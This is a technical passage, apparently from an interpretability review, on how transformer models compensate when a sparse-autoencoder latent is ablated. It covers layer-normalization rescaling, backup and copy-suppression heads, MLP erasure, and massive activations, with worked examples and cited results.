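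At an earlier layer, the same overlap could hide self-repair. Suppose a latent contributes 0.80 to the logit, but removing its whole direction takes away 1.07 because of the overlap. If later layers then restore 0.27, the logit falls by 0.80, and those layers appear not to have responded.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent in the last layer of a two-layer model that fires when "board" should come next because the text is repeating an earlier passage. The latent's direct effect was largest on "board", and 82% of the extra loss from ablating it came from places where "board" was the correct next word. Both results point to the same function, but comparing them does not show how much of the latent's contribution survived.

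Munigety's name latents, from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, provide indirect evidence about what later layers do. With the usual IOI wording, removing a name's latent lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.89 on prompts where that name was the answer. When Munigety reworded the prompts to end with phrases like "it was John who handed a drink to", the average drop was only 0.42, even though the latents' activations were just 10–20% lower.

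A latent's decoder direction is fixed, so its direct contribution should also have fallen by about 10–20%, unless the normalization scale changed a great deal. The total effect fell by more than half, and for the latent tied to the name Sid it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The later layers must therefore have responded differently to the ablation when the sentence changed. This is probably the best available evidence that the downstream response to losing a single latent depends on context, but it does not prove self-repair. Later heads may have restored more of the loss in the reworded sentences, or they may have relied on the latent only in the original ones. Knowing D would show which explanation is right.

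Munigety's figures also suggest that these latents don't compensate for one another. The ten latents with individual results belong to ten different names, and removing each one lowered the logit difference for its own name by an average of 0.65. The prompts used 16 names, so if the effects simply add up, removing all ten should lower the average over all prompts by about 0.41. The measured drop was 0.39. If the latents had been compensating for one another, the drop would have been larger than 0.41. This result is unsurprising because the latents stand for different names, and it doesn't show whether something else compensates when each one is removed.

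Removing a set of latents can sharply reduce a model's accuracy on a task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removing nine latents at the last position of the prompt cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing comparable random sets left it at 93.6% on average. Across all tasks and autoencoder types, the drop ranged from 4 to 82 percentage points. In the worst cases, later layers didn't restore enough to keep the answer correct, but accuracy doesn't measure how much of any one latent's contribution they restored.

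There is also some evidence that other latents can compensate for an ablated one. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some latents stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed, though its evidence comes from sets of latents. A latent that switches on after an ablation counts as self-repair only if its own contribution to the logit replaces part of what was lost, and it may instead push the output in some other direction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to find attention heads that become important only after others are removed, but nobody seems to have applied it to single latents.

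Ablating a latent may also have no effect because the latent never fired. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy model with known features and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched latents did not fire when their feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, 1 of 7 matched latents did not fire. In these cases D and T are both zero and there is nothing to repair, so the latent's activation is the first thing to check after a null result.

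### What carries over from heads to latents

If a latent's vector and a head's output were identical, later layers would respond the same way to removing either one at the same point in the model. How well the results for heads apply to latents therefore depends on how the vectors differ.

A latent is usually a smaller edit than a head, which suggests a smaller response. That is reasonable for the size of the response in logits, but it doesn't follow that later layers restore a smaller fraction of the loss. Write u for the vector G(w − w̄)/S, which converts a change in the residual stream into a direct change in the centred logit, and g for the gradient of that logit with respect to the stream at the latent's layer. The gradient includes the response of all later layers. For a small edit,

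D = f (u · d)

T ≈ −f (g · d)

C ≈ f (u − g) · d

C/D ≈ 1 − (g · d)/(u · d)

The activation f cancels out of the last line. As long as later layers respond roughly in proportion to the edit, the repaired fraction depends on the latent's direction and the context, not on the edit's size. Size matters when the response has a threshold. For example, if a backup head switches on only after most of a signal is gone, a small edit might never trigger it.

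Guo and colleagues' gradient estimate usually had the right sign, which gives some reason to think that the proportional case is common. But the sign is fairly easy to get right, and the estimated size of the effect could still be well off. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a vision model. It compares removing a block's output with random changes of the same size, and finds that compensation depends on what the block computed rather than on how large the change was. Blocks are much larger than latents, so this supports the argument only by analogy.

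Some latents evidently have effects as large as those of important attention heads, although logits in different models are not strictly comparable. Rushing and Nanda treat a direct effect above 1 as large for a head and say it can occasionally reach 4. The selected latents at layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B moved their top token's logit by a median of 7.1.

The direction of the edit is a bigger obstacle to applying results from heads to latents. A head's output mixes several directions, and later layers may treat each one differently. Suppose a head contributes 0.6 through one direction and 0.4 through another. If later layers restore 0.5 of the 0.6 and none of the 0.4, the head's ablation is 50% repaired. Ablating a latent that captures only the first direction would be 83% repaired, and ablating one that captures only the second would not be repaired at all. Averages for heads are therefore a weak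 guide to any particular latent, and repair may vary even more across latents than across heads.

Single neurons are a better comparison because a neuron, like a latent, adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for 53–57% of the effect. They changed these neurons' activations by measured amounts and recorded how 81 later directions in the models' weights responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, with 52 offsetting it and 16 adding to it.

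So changing one or two vectors is enough to produce both self-repair and downstream breakage. But the neurons were exceptionally important, and Ahmad and colleagues picked the later directions because they promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. An ordinary latent may trigger a much weaker response, and the ratio of 52 to 16 is little evidence of what is typical.

Ablating a latent in the residual stream can also remove more of a signal than ablating a head or neuron. If three heads each write a signal for the answer "Mary", ablating one leaves the other two copies in the stream. A latent at a later layer may represent all three together, so ablating it removes the combined signal. Later components then have less of the signal to read at that position, which should make repair harder. D is also larger, so repairing even a modest fraction of it could amount to many logits. How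 much of the signal is removed depends on the autoencoder, because some of it may be in other latents or in the error term.

Later layers may still be able to recompute the information that an ablation removes. Removing a latent at the last position does not change the earlier positions, so later heads can still attend to the name Mary and copy it. It would be much harder to recompute information that the model had worked out over many layers and stored only at the last position. Self-repair is therefore more likely for a latent that copies something from the context than for one that holds the result of a long computation. Removing the latent at every position would make recomputation harder, but would also remove information that other tokens need.

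How much later layers undo may also depend on what the latent represents. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some heads detect that a task still needs doing, carry it out, and leave a signal that it is finished. If the first head fails, a later one can still detect the unfinished task and do it. If this is right, removing a latent that represents the finished result should trigger self-repair, but removing one that represents the request should not, because later heads could no longer detect the task. Rushing and Nanda call this idea speculative and mention evidence against it. For example, heads that attend to the previous token, or that continue a repeated sequence, did not seem to show self-repair. No one has yet tested the prediction on latents.

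## Separating out the effect of layer normalization

In the running example, the model recovers 0.632 of the latent's 0.80 logits after the ablation, including 0.232 from the final normalization. A researcher who doesn't separate out this share may look for a backup component that doesn't exist.

### How a change of scale moves a logit

Suppose first that nothing after the latent responds, and write L for the clean centred logit. Ablation turns the final residual stream r into r − f d and the scale S into S′. Whatever is left in the stream used to be divided by S and is now divided by S′, so the new logit is (S/S′)(L − D). Subtracting L gives the total effect:

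T = (S/S′ − 1) L + (S/S′)(−D)

In place of −D, Rushing and Nanda have the change in a head's direct effect, which also covers replacement values other than zero. The first term is the rescaling of a logit that was mostly there already, and the second is the lost contribution, slightly enlarged. Adding D to both sides gives the part of the net compensation C that comes from normalization:

C = (S/S′ − 1)(L − D)

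With L = 12.0, D = 0.80 and S/S′ = 1.02, normalization adds 0.02 × (12.0 − 0.80) = 0.224 to the logit. In the full example, later attention and MLPs also add 0.40, which raises the logit at the clean scale from 11.2 to 11.6, so normalization adds 0.02 × 11.6 = 0.232.

For normalization alone to raise the logit, the ratio must exceed 1.071 for a latent with a D of 0.80 but only 1.017 for one with a D of 0.20. Overcorrection is therefore weak evidence of a backup when D is small and the logit is large.

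LayerNorm adds a learned constant after dividing by the scale, and L must exclude that constant's contribution. Gemma-2 models cap their final logits, so for them the formula applies to the logits before the cap. The logits also need to be centred, because only the change in a token's centred logit is informative about its probability. For example, if a token's raw logit is −88 and the vocabulary's average is −100, its centred logit is 12. A ratio of 1.02 then lowers the raw logit by 1.76 but raises the centred logit by 0.24.

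### The same ratio in a margin between two tokens

Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same number, so subtracting one logit from another removes most of the effect. If two tokens have logits of 12.0 and 10.0, a scaling ratio of 1.02 adds 0.24 to the first and 0.20 to the second, so the margin between them grows by only 0.04. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a ten-logit margin would grow by 0.2.

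The amount of self-repair found thus depends on the metric. In Munigety's IOI experiment, where the clean logit difference was about 3.7, a ratio of 1.02 would have added only about 0.06, compared with an average drop of 0.67. The same ratio could hide a third of a latent's effect on a single large logit.

Rescaling slightly raises the probability of the token that already has the highest logit. It can't by itself change which token that is, apart from small effects of the LayerNorm constant. If an ablation changes the model's answer, something other than the scale must have changed.

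### When removing a latent shrinks the stream

The ratio S/S′ depends on two quantities. One is the latent's share of the final stream, s, which is its activation divided by the stream's length when the decoder direction has length one. The other is the cosine c between the decoder direction and the stream. RMSNorm's scale is proportional to the stream's length, so

S/S′ = 1 / √(1 − 2sc + s²)

The stream shrinks only if 2c is greater than s. The same formula holds for LayerNorm once each vector's mean has been subtracted from its coordinates. The last column below assumes that the latent does not contribute directly to the token.

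| Share s | Cosine c | S/S′ | Change in a logit of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.026 | +0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.005 | +0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.995 | −0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.006 | +0.07 |

An active latent is part of the stream, so its cosine with the stream is s if everything else in the stream is at right angles to it. In that case, shown in the second row, ablating the latent always shrinks the stream. Ablation makes the stream grow only if the rest of the stream points against the latent strongly enough to cancel more than half of the latent's contribution.

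A latent's share of the residual stream has to be measured at the end of the model, because the stream's norm usually grows a lot from layer to layer. A latent that supplies a tenth of the stream at layer 5 may supply very little of the final stream. Rushing and Nanda mention that ablating a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M reduces the stream's norm by around 5%.

A single latent should usually change the scale by less than a head does, but normalization doesn't necessarily repair a smaller fraction of the loss, because a small latent also has a small D. For a small edit, with u again the vector that converts a change in the final stream into a change in the centred logit,

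C/D ≈ cos(d, r) × cos(u, r) / cos(u, d)

The activation cancels, leaving only angles. If the decoder direction is nearly orthogonal to u, the latent contributes little to the token's logit, and rescaling may account for most of its measured effect. In the first row of the table, for example, removing the latent raises the logit by 0.31, and a researcher without a value for D might conclude that the latent had been suppressing the token.

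### Later responses and the scales inside layers

These formulas are exact only if nothing between the latent and the final normalization responds to the ablation. Otherwise, S′ also depends on the response. Suppose later layers write −0.7 f d in the intact model, cancelling most of the latent, and the rest of the stream is at right angles to d. The final stream then contains 0.3 f d. If those layers kept writing the same thing after the ablation, the stream would contain −0.7 f d and be longer than before. If they stopped, it would contain nothing along d and be shorter. A researcher can't predict which will happen from the geometry at the latent's own layer.

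Each later attention or MLP layer also reads its own normalized copy of the stream. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how changing one component changes the normalization scale, and with it the size of every other component's contribution to the layer's input. A later head that never reads the latent's direction may therefore still receive a slightly larger version of everything it does read. Its attention can become a little sharper, and some MLP neurons can cross their activation threshold.

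All of this reaches the logits through changed head and MLP outputs. In the running example it would be part of the 0.40, while the 0.232 covers only the final layer normalization scale.

### How much normalization repairs when heads are ablated

No one seems to have published measurements of how much of the self-repair comes from normalization for single latents, so the available numbers are for attention heads. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the normalization scale nearly always shrank on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. They suggest that when a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components are probably promoting it too, so the head's output points the same way as the rest of the residual stream. Choosing tokens by direct effect exaggerates how much the scale shrinks, and testing a latent only where it fires most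 strongly probably does too, since its share of the stream tends to be largest there.

The amount of rescaling varies from head to head. For one head in GPT-2 Small, replacing the output with zero changed the scale much more than replacing it with its mean or with the head's output on other text. For another head in the same layer, all three replacements gave similar ratios.

To measure how much of the repair comes from normalization, Rushing and Nanda summed the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLPs, subtracted that sum from the total self-repair, and attributed the remainder to the final normalization scale. They then divided the remainder by the head's direct effect on each token. Averaged over the top 2% of tokens, this ratio was around 30% in many layers of most models.

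Rushing and Nanda limited each token's ratio to between 0 and 100%, so an average of 30% needs careful interpretation. Normalization could restore 30% of the direct effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the others. They acknowledge that the second reading is partly right. The lower limit also raises the average. If normalization restored 30% on half the tokens and deepened the loss by 30% on the other half, the true average would be zero and the limited one 15%.

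The paper also describes the 30% inconsistently, in some places as a share of the direct effect and in others as a share of the self-repair. The calculation uses the direct effect as the denominator. In the running example, normalization's 0.232 is 29% of the direct contribution but 37% of the net compensation.

A different comparison avoids these limits. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed each GPT-2 Small head's direct effect in two ways. One calculation held the final normalization scale at its clean value, as in the definition of D. The other subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputed the scale. Because no later layers are involved, the difference is the C that normalization alone produces. Its average size was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect, with a wide confidence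 interval of 30% to 66%.

This result shows that a D computed at the clean scale can be far from the effect of deleting the same vector at the end of the model, even with every later component held still. It doesn't mean that normalization repairs half of a typical head's contribution. Baroni and colleagues averaged absolute differences, so tokens on which rescaling made the loss worse count as much as tokens on which it helped. They also used all tokens, including the many on which a head does almost nothing. Their formula doesn't centre the logits, so part of the difference may be a shift common to the whole vocabulary.

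### Why a later audit found almost none

Ahmad and colleagues give a much smaller estimate. They altered the neurons that carry a model's true-or-false verdict and found that renormalization accounts for at most 4.5% of the resulting change in later neurons. To get this limit, they measured the length of the final stream before (S) and after (S′) the intervention, on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models. If only the scale had changed, every later neuron's contribution would have been multiplied by S/S′. In half of the cases they tabulated, rescaling would have moved the neuron's contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change. Rescaling also can't explain why one neuron's contribution in Gemma-2-9B went from −1.42 to +1.22 on true statements, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

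The two results hardly conflict, because the audit measures how much rescaling changes one later neuron's contribution, while the 30% figure includes the effect of rescaling on the whole logit. On false statements, an ordinary swap gave Gemma a rescaling ratio of about 1.08. That changes a neuron's contribution of −0.72 by only −0.06, but it would add 0.96 to a centred logit of 12. The audit also measured the verdict as a margin between words for "true" and words for "false", and most of the rescaling cancels in that margin.

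Ahmad and colleagues also used a different intervention. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the opposite kind of statement, or pushed it further in that direction, so a new vector took the old one's place in the stream. A large enough push makes the new vector longer than the old one, which increases the stream's norm. On true statements in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio fell to 0.89 at four times the ordinary swap. Setting a latent to zero removes its vector without replacing it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their audit does not carry over to deletion, and they recommend freezing the scale in that case.

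### Freezing the scale and comparing

To isolate the effect of the final normalization, a researcher records S at each position during the clean pass, ablates the latent as usual, and divides the ablated stream by the recorded S instead of its own scale. The resulting total effect includes only the lost contribution and the changes in later attention and MLPs. In the running example it is −0.40, compared with −0.168 in the ordinary run, and the difference of 0.232 is due to normalization. Because the final normalization comes after all the layers, a researcher who has saved the ablated run's final stream can calculate this effect without another forward pass.

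Freezing the scales inside later layers requires another forward pass, because each of those layers has to run on a different input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports results from freezing the scales of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small. The researchers first replayed the recorded scales on an intact pass and checked that the logits matched the originals to within 0.001. This check would also be worth running for latents. They then looked for the known backup name movers by ranking heads on how much their ablation effects grew once the name movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time with normal scaling and 98.3% of the time with the scales frozen.

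With the normalization scale frozen, the backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads went from about zero to slightly negative. So rescaling had not created the backups in this circuit, but it had made unrelated heads look a little more like backups. It could also make unrelated components look as if they take over from an ablated latent, though nobody appears to have checked.

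Three runs are enough to locate the effect of layer normalization. An ordinary ablation gives C, freezing the final scale removes the last normalization's contribution to it, and freezing all the scales also removes the contribution of the earlier normalizations. The differences between runs may not be independent, because changing an early scale affects the outputs of later layers, which in turn affect the final scale.

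For large numbers of latents, the gradient estimate of T can also be computed with the normalization scales treated as constants during the backward pass, as Edin and colleagues do. Comparing this gradient with the ordinary one gives a rough normalization share for every latent at a layer, but it is reliable only for small edits. Removing the normalization may not make such estimates much better. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with fixed scales, which slightly reduced performance, and found that gradient estimates of ablation effects did not significantly improve, so other nonlinearities must cause much of the error.

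T should be reported both with and without freezing the normalization scale, to avoid deciding in advance whether rescaling is part of a latent's real effect or a side effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing to keep an ablated model closer to its normal behaviour, but the intact model does rescale, and some components may rely on this. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons", which researchers think adjust the model's certainty partly through the normalization scale. Baroni and colleagues found them inactive in the models without LayerNorm. If a latent did the same job, freezing the scale would remove its real effect along with the side effect of ablation.

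### Latents aligned with massive activations

Some latents have large ablation effects that look like the result of normalization but mostly have another cause. Many language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few token positions. In the middle layers, these can put 70–99.9% of the activation variance along a single direction. An autoencoder has to reconstruct this direction, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that many do so with dozens of latents that are only partly aligned with it. The components of their vectors perpendicular to the direction cancel one another.

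Suppose the stream has a component of 100 along the dominant direction, and two latents rebuild it, each at 60 degrees to that direction on opposite sides. Each needs an activation of 100, which writes 50 along the direction and 86.6 to the side, and the sideways parts cancel. Removing one latent leaves 50 along the direction and an uncancelled 86.6 to the side. The remaining vector still has length 100, so the scale doesn't change, but the vector has turned by 60 degrees. Later layers then receive an activation that the model would probably never produce, and freezing the scale doesn't prevent this. Keeping the error term doesn't help either, because the removed vector is the same.

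The experiments fit this account in most models. Removing the whole vectors of the 50 GPT-2 latents with the largest effects, one at a time, raised the loss by a total of 4.834. Removing only the parts at right angles to the dominant direction raised it by 4.713, and removing only the parts along that direction raised it by 0.055. In Llama-3.1-8B, the right-angle parts reproduced a smaller share of the whole-vector effect, 71%. Removing many such latents together can reverse the pattern, because their right-angle parts are then removed together and no longer have to be cancelled. When the researchers removed 141 partly aligned latents from Qwen-2.5-7B in one pass, the parts along the dominant direction caused most of the damage.

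Removing the dominant direction changes the normalization scales inside later layers, with results that are hard to predict. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes setting four massive coordinates to zero at the input of every full-attention layer. In a model with 340 million parameters, this lowered the average score on four extraction and question-answering tasks from 28.9% to 4.5%, but only to 15.2% with the scales frozen. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, freezing made the damage worse, with an average of 22.3% when the scales were frozen and 28.9% when they were not. The experiment removed coordinates rather than latents, but its results are a reason not to treat the frozen run as the undistorted one.

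A single latent can have a large T for reasons that have little to do with what it represents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, an average of 47 of the 50 GPT-2 latents with the largest ablation effects had no close match when the autoencoder was retrained from a different starting point. The paper recommends leaving out any latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01, which removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of active latents. In GPT-2, this reduced the top 50's average effect on loss from 0.097 to 0.013, and 77.5% of the new top 50 recurred after retraining. Skipping the first token is simpler but doesn't always work. It lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

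## Tracing the response of later attention heads and MLPs

Rescaling accounts for 0.232 of the 0.632 logits that the model recovers in the running example. The other 0.40 comes from later layers whose outputs change when the latent is ablated, with 0.15 from attention and 0.25 from MLPs. Explaining these changes requires finding the heads and neurons responsible and examining their behavior before the ablation. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from ablating heads and layers rather than single latents.

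### Accounting for each component

The two passes that give D and T also give the breakdown. At the position where the researcher reads the logit, they record the output o of every later head and MLP in both passes and convert each one to logits at the clean scale:

a = (w − w̄) · G o / S

The change in a between the passes is that component's share of the response. Because S stays fixed, the effect of final rescaling goes into a separate normalization term, N, and

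C = (sum of the changes in a) + N

Rushing and Nanda computed N as the remainder after subtracting the other changes from C. The terms then always sum to C, so if the code skips a layer, that layer's change is counted in N and looks like an effect of normalization. It is safer to compute N separately from the two recorded scales, as (S/S′ − 1) times the ablated logit at the clean scale, and then compare the total with the measured C. In the running example, 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.232 = 0.632, which matches the measured C. Another check is that components before the latent should not change at all.

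In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated attention heads that retrieve a name from the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the sum of the terms matched the measured output to within 0.004 logits.

The totals for attention and MLPs can hide larger changes in both directions. Here is one invented way to reach 0.15 and 0.25:

| Component | Clean | After ablation | Change | Reading |
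|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.05 | 0.22 | +0.17 | Backup |
| Head B | −0.30 | −0.18 | +0.12 | Weaker suppression |
| Head C | 0.40 | 0.26 | −0.14 | Relied on the latent |
| MLP X | −0.50 | −0.20 | +0.30 | Weaker erasure |
| Other MLPs | 1.10 | 1.05 | −0.05 | Small losses |

The gains total 0.59 and the losses 0.19. The clean values matter as much as the changes. Head A had little effect before the ablation and now promotes the token, while MLP X still suppresses it, but less than before. Both changes count as self-repair, but only Head A replaces any of the latent's contribution.

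This accounting measures only direct contributions. A middle-layer head might respond by passing information to later heads, in which case its own value of a would barely change and the accounting would attribute the response to the later heads. Ahmad and colleagues point out that reading contributions through the unembedding becomes less reliable further from the output, and argue that this is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers.

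### Later heads that do the same job

After the ablation, later heads can still attend to the task cue in the prompt, and a head that can also copy names may now do so. Rushing and Nanda's idea that heads leave a signal when a task is finished would explain why such a head does not normally copy names.

Two further observations by Rushing and Nanda support this idea. When they gave the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read, the backups began copying names. So the backups can already copy names, but something that the layers in between write to the stream normally stops them. Rushing and Nanda also found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose direct effect shrank as they added more of its own output to its input, as one would expect if the output itself signals that the task has already been done. Other heads became stronger instead, so this is not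 a general rule.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-2 Small's weights to work out how name movers affect the attention of later heads. Backup heads attend less to a name when a name mover has copied it. When the name mover is ablated, they attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

The signal that controls the backup heads is mostly separate from the prediction. Keeping the normalization scale fixed, McDougall and colleagues fed later heads the change that an ablation causes in the name movers' output, with or without the part along the correct name's unembedding vector. Leaving out that part made little difference for most backup heads, so these heads must be responding to something in the other directions.

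D depends only on how far a latent's decoder direction points along the token's unembedding vector, relative to the average unembedding vector. If backup heads read other directions, D is a poor predictor of whether they will respond to an ablation. Ablating a latent with a large D might not affect them, while ablating one with a D near zero might trigger them and so raise the logit. Nobody has tested this on latents.

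A head's response is fairly easy to trace when the researcher ablates the latent at only one position. The ablation doesn't change earlier positions, so a later head can get only the same information from them. Apart from what it reads at its own position, the head can respond only by changing how much it attends to each token. Comparing its attention with and without the ablation therefore shows where a new contribution comes from. If Head A's extra 0.17 comes from attending more to "Mary", it is copying the name from the prompt.

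### Copy suppression

Some heads lower the logit of a token that earlier layers have predicted, which is the opposite of what name movers do. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, on ordinary web text and called its behavior copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

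The head's weights fit this description for most of the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to that token. In a second test, ablating everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

Copy suppression causes self-repair because the head has less to suppress once the copied prediction is weaker. In the IOI task, the negative name movers work this way. After ablating the name movers, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference with its contribution in the intact model. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. They were acting on the same name as the backup heads but responded in the opposite way:

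| Head | When a name mover has copied the name | After ablating the name mover |
|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Attends to the name more and suppresses it | Attends less and suppresses less |
| Backup head | Attends to the name less | Attends more and copies it |

The same mechanism can also offset the loss of a component that suppresses a token. If head 7 in layer 10 is ablated, the copied prediction remains in the residual stream, where the second negative head, in layer 11, can suppress it. For a latent that pushes a copied token down, this would make both C and D negative.

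Copy suppression can only act by attending to an earlier occurrence of the token. If it causes a latent's repair, the repair should be larger where the word the latent promotes has already appeared in the text. This would be a simple test for latents tied to a single word, but no one seems to have run it.

A suppressing head that stops completely restores only what it was taking away, unless it starts promoting the token. The size of its contribution in the clean run is therefore a rough upper limit on how much it can restore. Gupta and colleagues found that the suppressing heads in GPT-2 XL reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the other name by 0.41. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads removed 0.32 of this reduction. Changes in all the other heads and MLPs added 0.51, out of a total repair of 0.97, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

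The response of later attention heads changes with model size. The suppressing heads removed about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the clean difference, in Pythia-410M, but only about 0.2 logits, or 5%, in Pythia-12B. When Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits, weaker suppression restored about 73% of the loss in the small model and little more than 10% in the large one. At a direct loss of about 0.8 logits, they found that the remaining attention heads offset about 80% of the loss that weaker suppression had not restored in the small model, and about 9% in the large one.

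Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot and then correct the excess. They measured the logit difference after every layer, and in the four smaller Pythia models it rose above its final value before falling back. In the two largest, it peaked at the output. The strength of suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot during training, but this is only a correlation. All these results come from ablating sets of heads on a single task, but they are still a reason not to assume that a latent in a model with several billion parameters will be repaired in the same way as one in GPT-2 Small.

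### Erasure by MLP neurons

MLPs can also cancel part of what an earlier component wrote. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, so the net effect is 0.3x. Zeroing the earlier component also removes the later one's −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the earlier component's direct effect was x. The cancellation is called erasure, and its loss after an ablation is called anti-erasure.

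A later component is erasing an earlier one only if its output changes when the earlier one is ablated. Opposite contributions in the clean pass don't prove this, because both components might be responding to something earlier in the model. In that case, ablating the earlier one would leave the later one unchanged.

Two toy models from McGrath and colleagues show how erasure differs from replacement. In both, an input u sets a component's output to x = u, and the model's output is y = x + f. With complete erasure, f is always −x, so y is zero before and after the ablation. With complete replacement, f is zero while x is intact and becomes u when x is ablated, so y stays at u. The total effect is zero and C equals D in both models, but the component affects the output only in the second, where it produces the whole output until it is ablated.

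McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and picked the 2% of tokens where that layer repaired the most. For each token, they then found the neuron that repaired the most. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the clean pass and a less negative one after the ablation, which is the pattern of anti-erasure. The MLP layer as a whole usually promoted the correct token, so its total effect alone would not have revealed the erasure.

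A few neurons can do a large part of the repair. Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where the direct effect of a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B was largest. In over 40% of these cases, the top repairing neuron alone restored at least 10% of that effect, although the MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. In the three smaller models they examined, most of the top repairing neurons were erasing in the clean pass, but in Llama-7B typically only the very top one was.

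Rushing and Nanda noticed that the neurons responsible also vary between prompts, though the same ones often did the repair throughout a single prompt. No neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens where the Pythia-160M head was repaired the most. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each erasing neuron may deal with a particular group of related words.

Choosing the top neuron separately for each token exaggerates its importance, because some of the thousands of neurons will show a large positive change by chance. The top neurons' changes can even add up to more than the total repair, since many other neurons contribute less than before. Gupta and colleagues avoid this exaggeration with heads by choosing the responding heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another. With neurons, this works only if the two sets contain similar text. A list of neurons chosen on news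 articles may be of little use for code, even if repair occurs in both.

The source of the response depends partly on depth. McGrath and colleagues found that attention played a considerably larger role when they ablated an early attention layer. By layer 22 of 32, the change in the MLPs was the better predictor of the total response. If later layers treat a latent's vector like the output of an attention layer, repair of a late-layer latent should also rely more on MLPs. The running example, with 0.25 from MLPs and 0.15 from attention, would fit a fairly late latent, but those numbers are invented, and no one has measured the balance for real latents.

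### Adjacent layers that cancel each other

Layers also cancel part of each other's output when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared what every pair of layers writes to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, a layer's output tended to point against the output of the layer just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such tendency. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and came mainly from the MLPs.

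Patrawala and colleagues then changed the earlier layer's output to see how the next layer would respond. The next layer opposed the output more when it was doubled and less when it was shrunk, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the output completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output. This happened most in early layers and looks like self-repair, although they note that it may have a different cause.

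Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer writing several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removing those that do not fit. For the number "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202", and the next might remove the wrong ones. If so, a latent could fire on a candidate feature that the next layer is about to remove. They did not test this interpretation. Their main support for selective removal was that the next layer reversed some parts of the earlier output almost completely while strengthening others.

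Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Closed Gates Leak*. They removed the previous layer's output from the next MLP's input and measured how much the MLP's output changed along the direction of the removed output. This separates what the MLP would write anyway from damping, their term for how much less it writes in that direction because the earlier output is present. Damping is closely related to self-repair because removing the earlier output also removes the damping, so the MLP writes that much more in the missing direction.

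The damping comes from the gate functions in the gated MLPs of many current models. Each neuron multiplies its input by a gate, and the usual gate functions, SiLU and GELU, are slightly negative when the gate is closed. A closed neuron therefore passes on a small negative multiple of its input. If its output weights point in the same direction as its input weights, it subtracts a little of that input from the residual stream. Between 62% and 83% of gates were closed on a typical token, so these small amounts add up. In all ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested, closed neurons of this kind accounted for 71–140% of the damping. The figure can exceed 100% because open neurons often have the opposite effect.

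This mechanism does not appear to be specific to what the previous layer has just written. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced that output with the same layer's output from another token, the MLP damped it as much or slightly more. The MLP also reversed some parts of the substituted output and strengthened others, as it had with the original, which removes much of the evidence for selective rejection.

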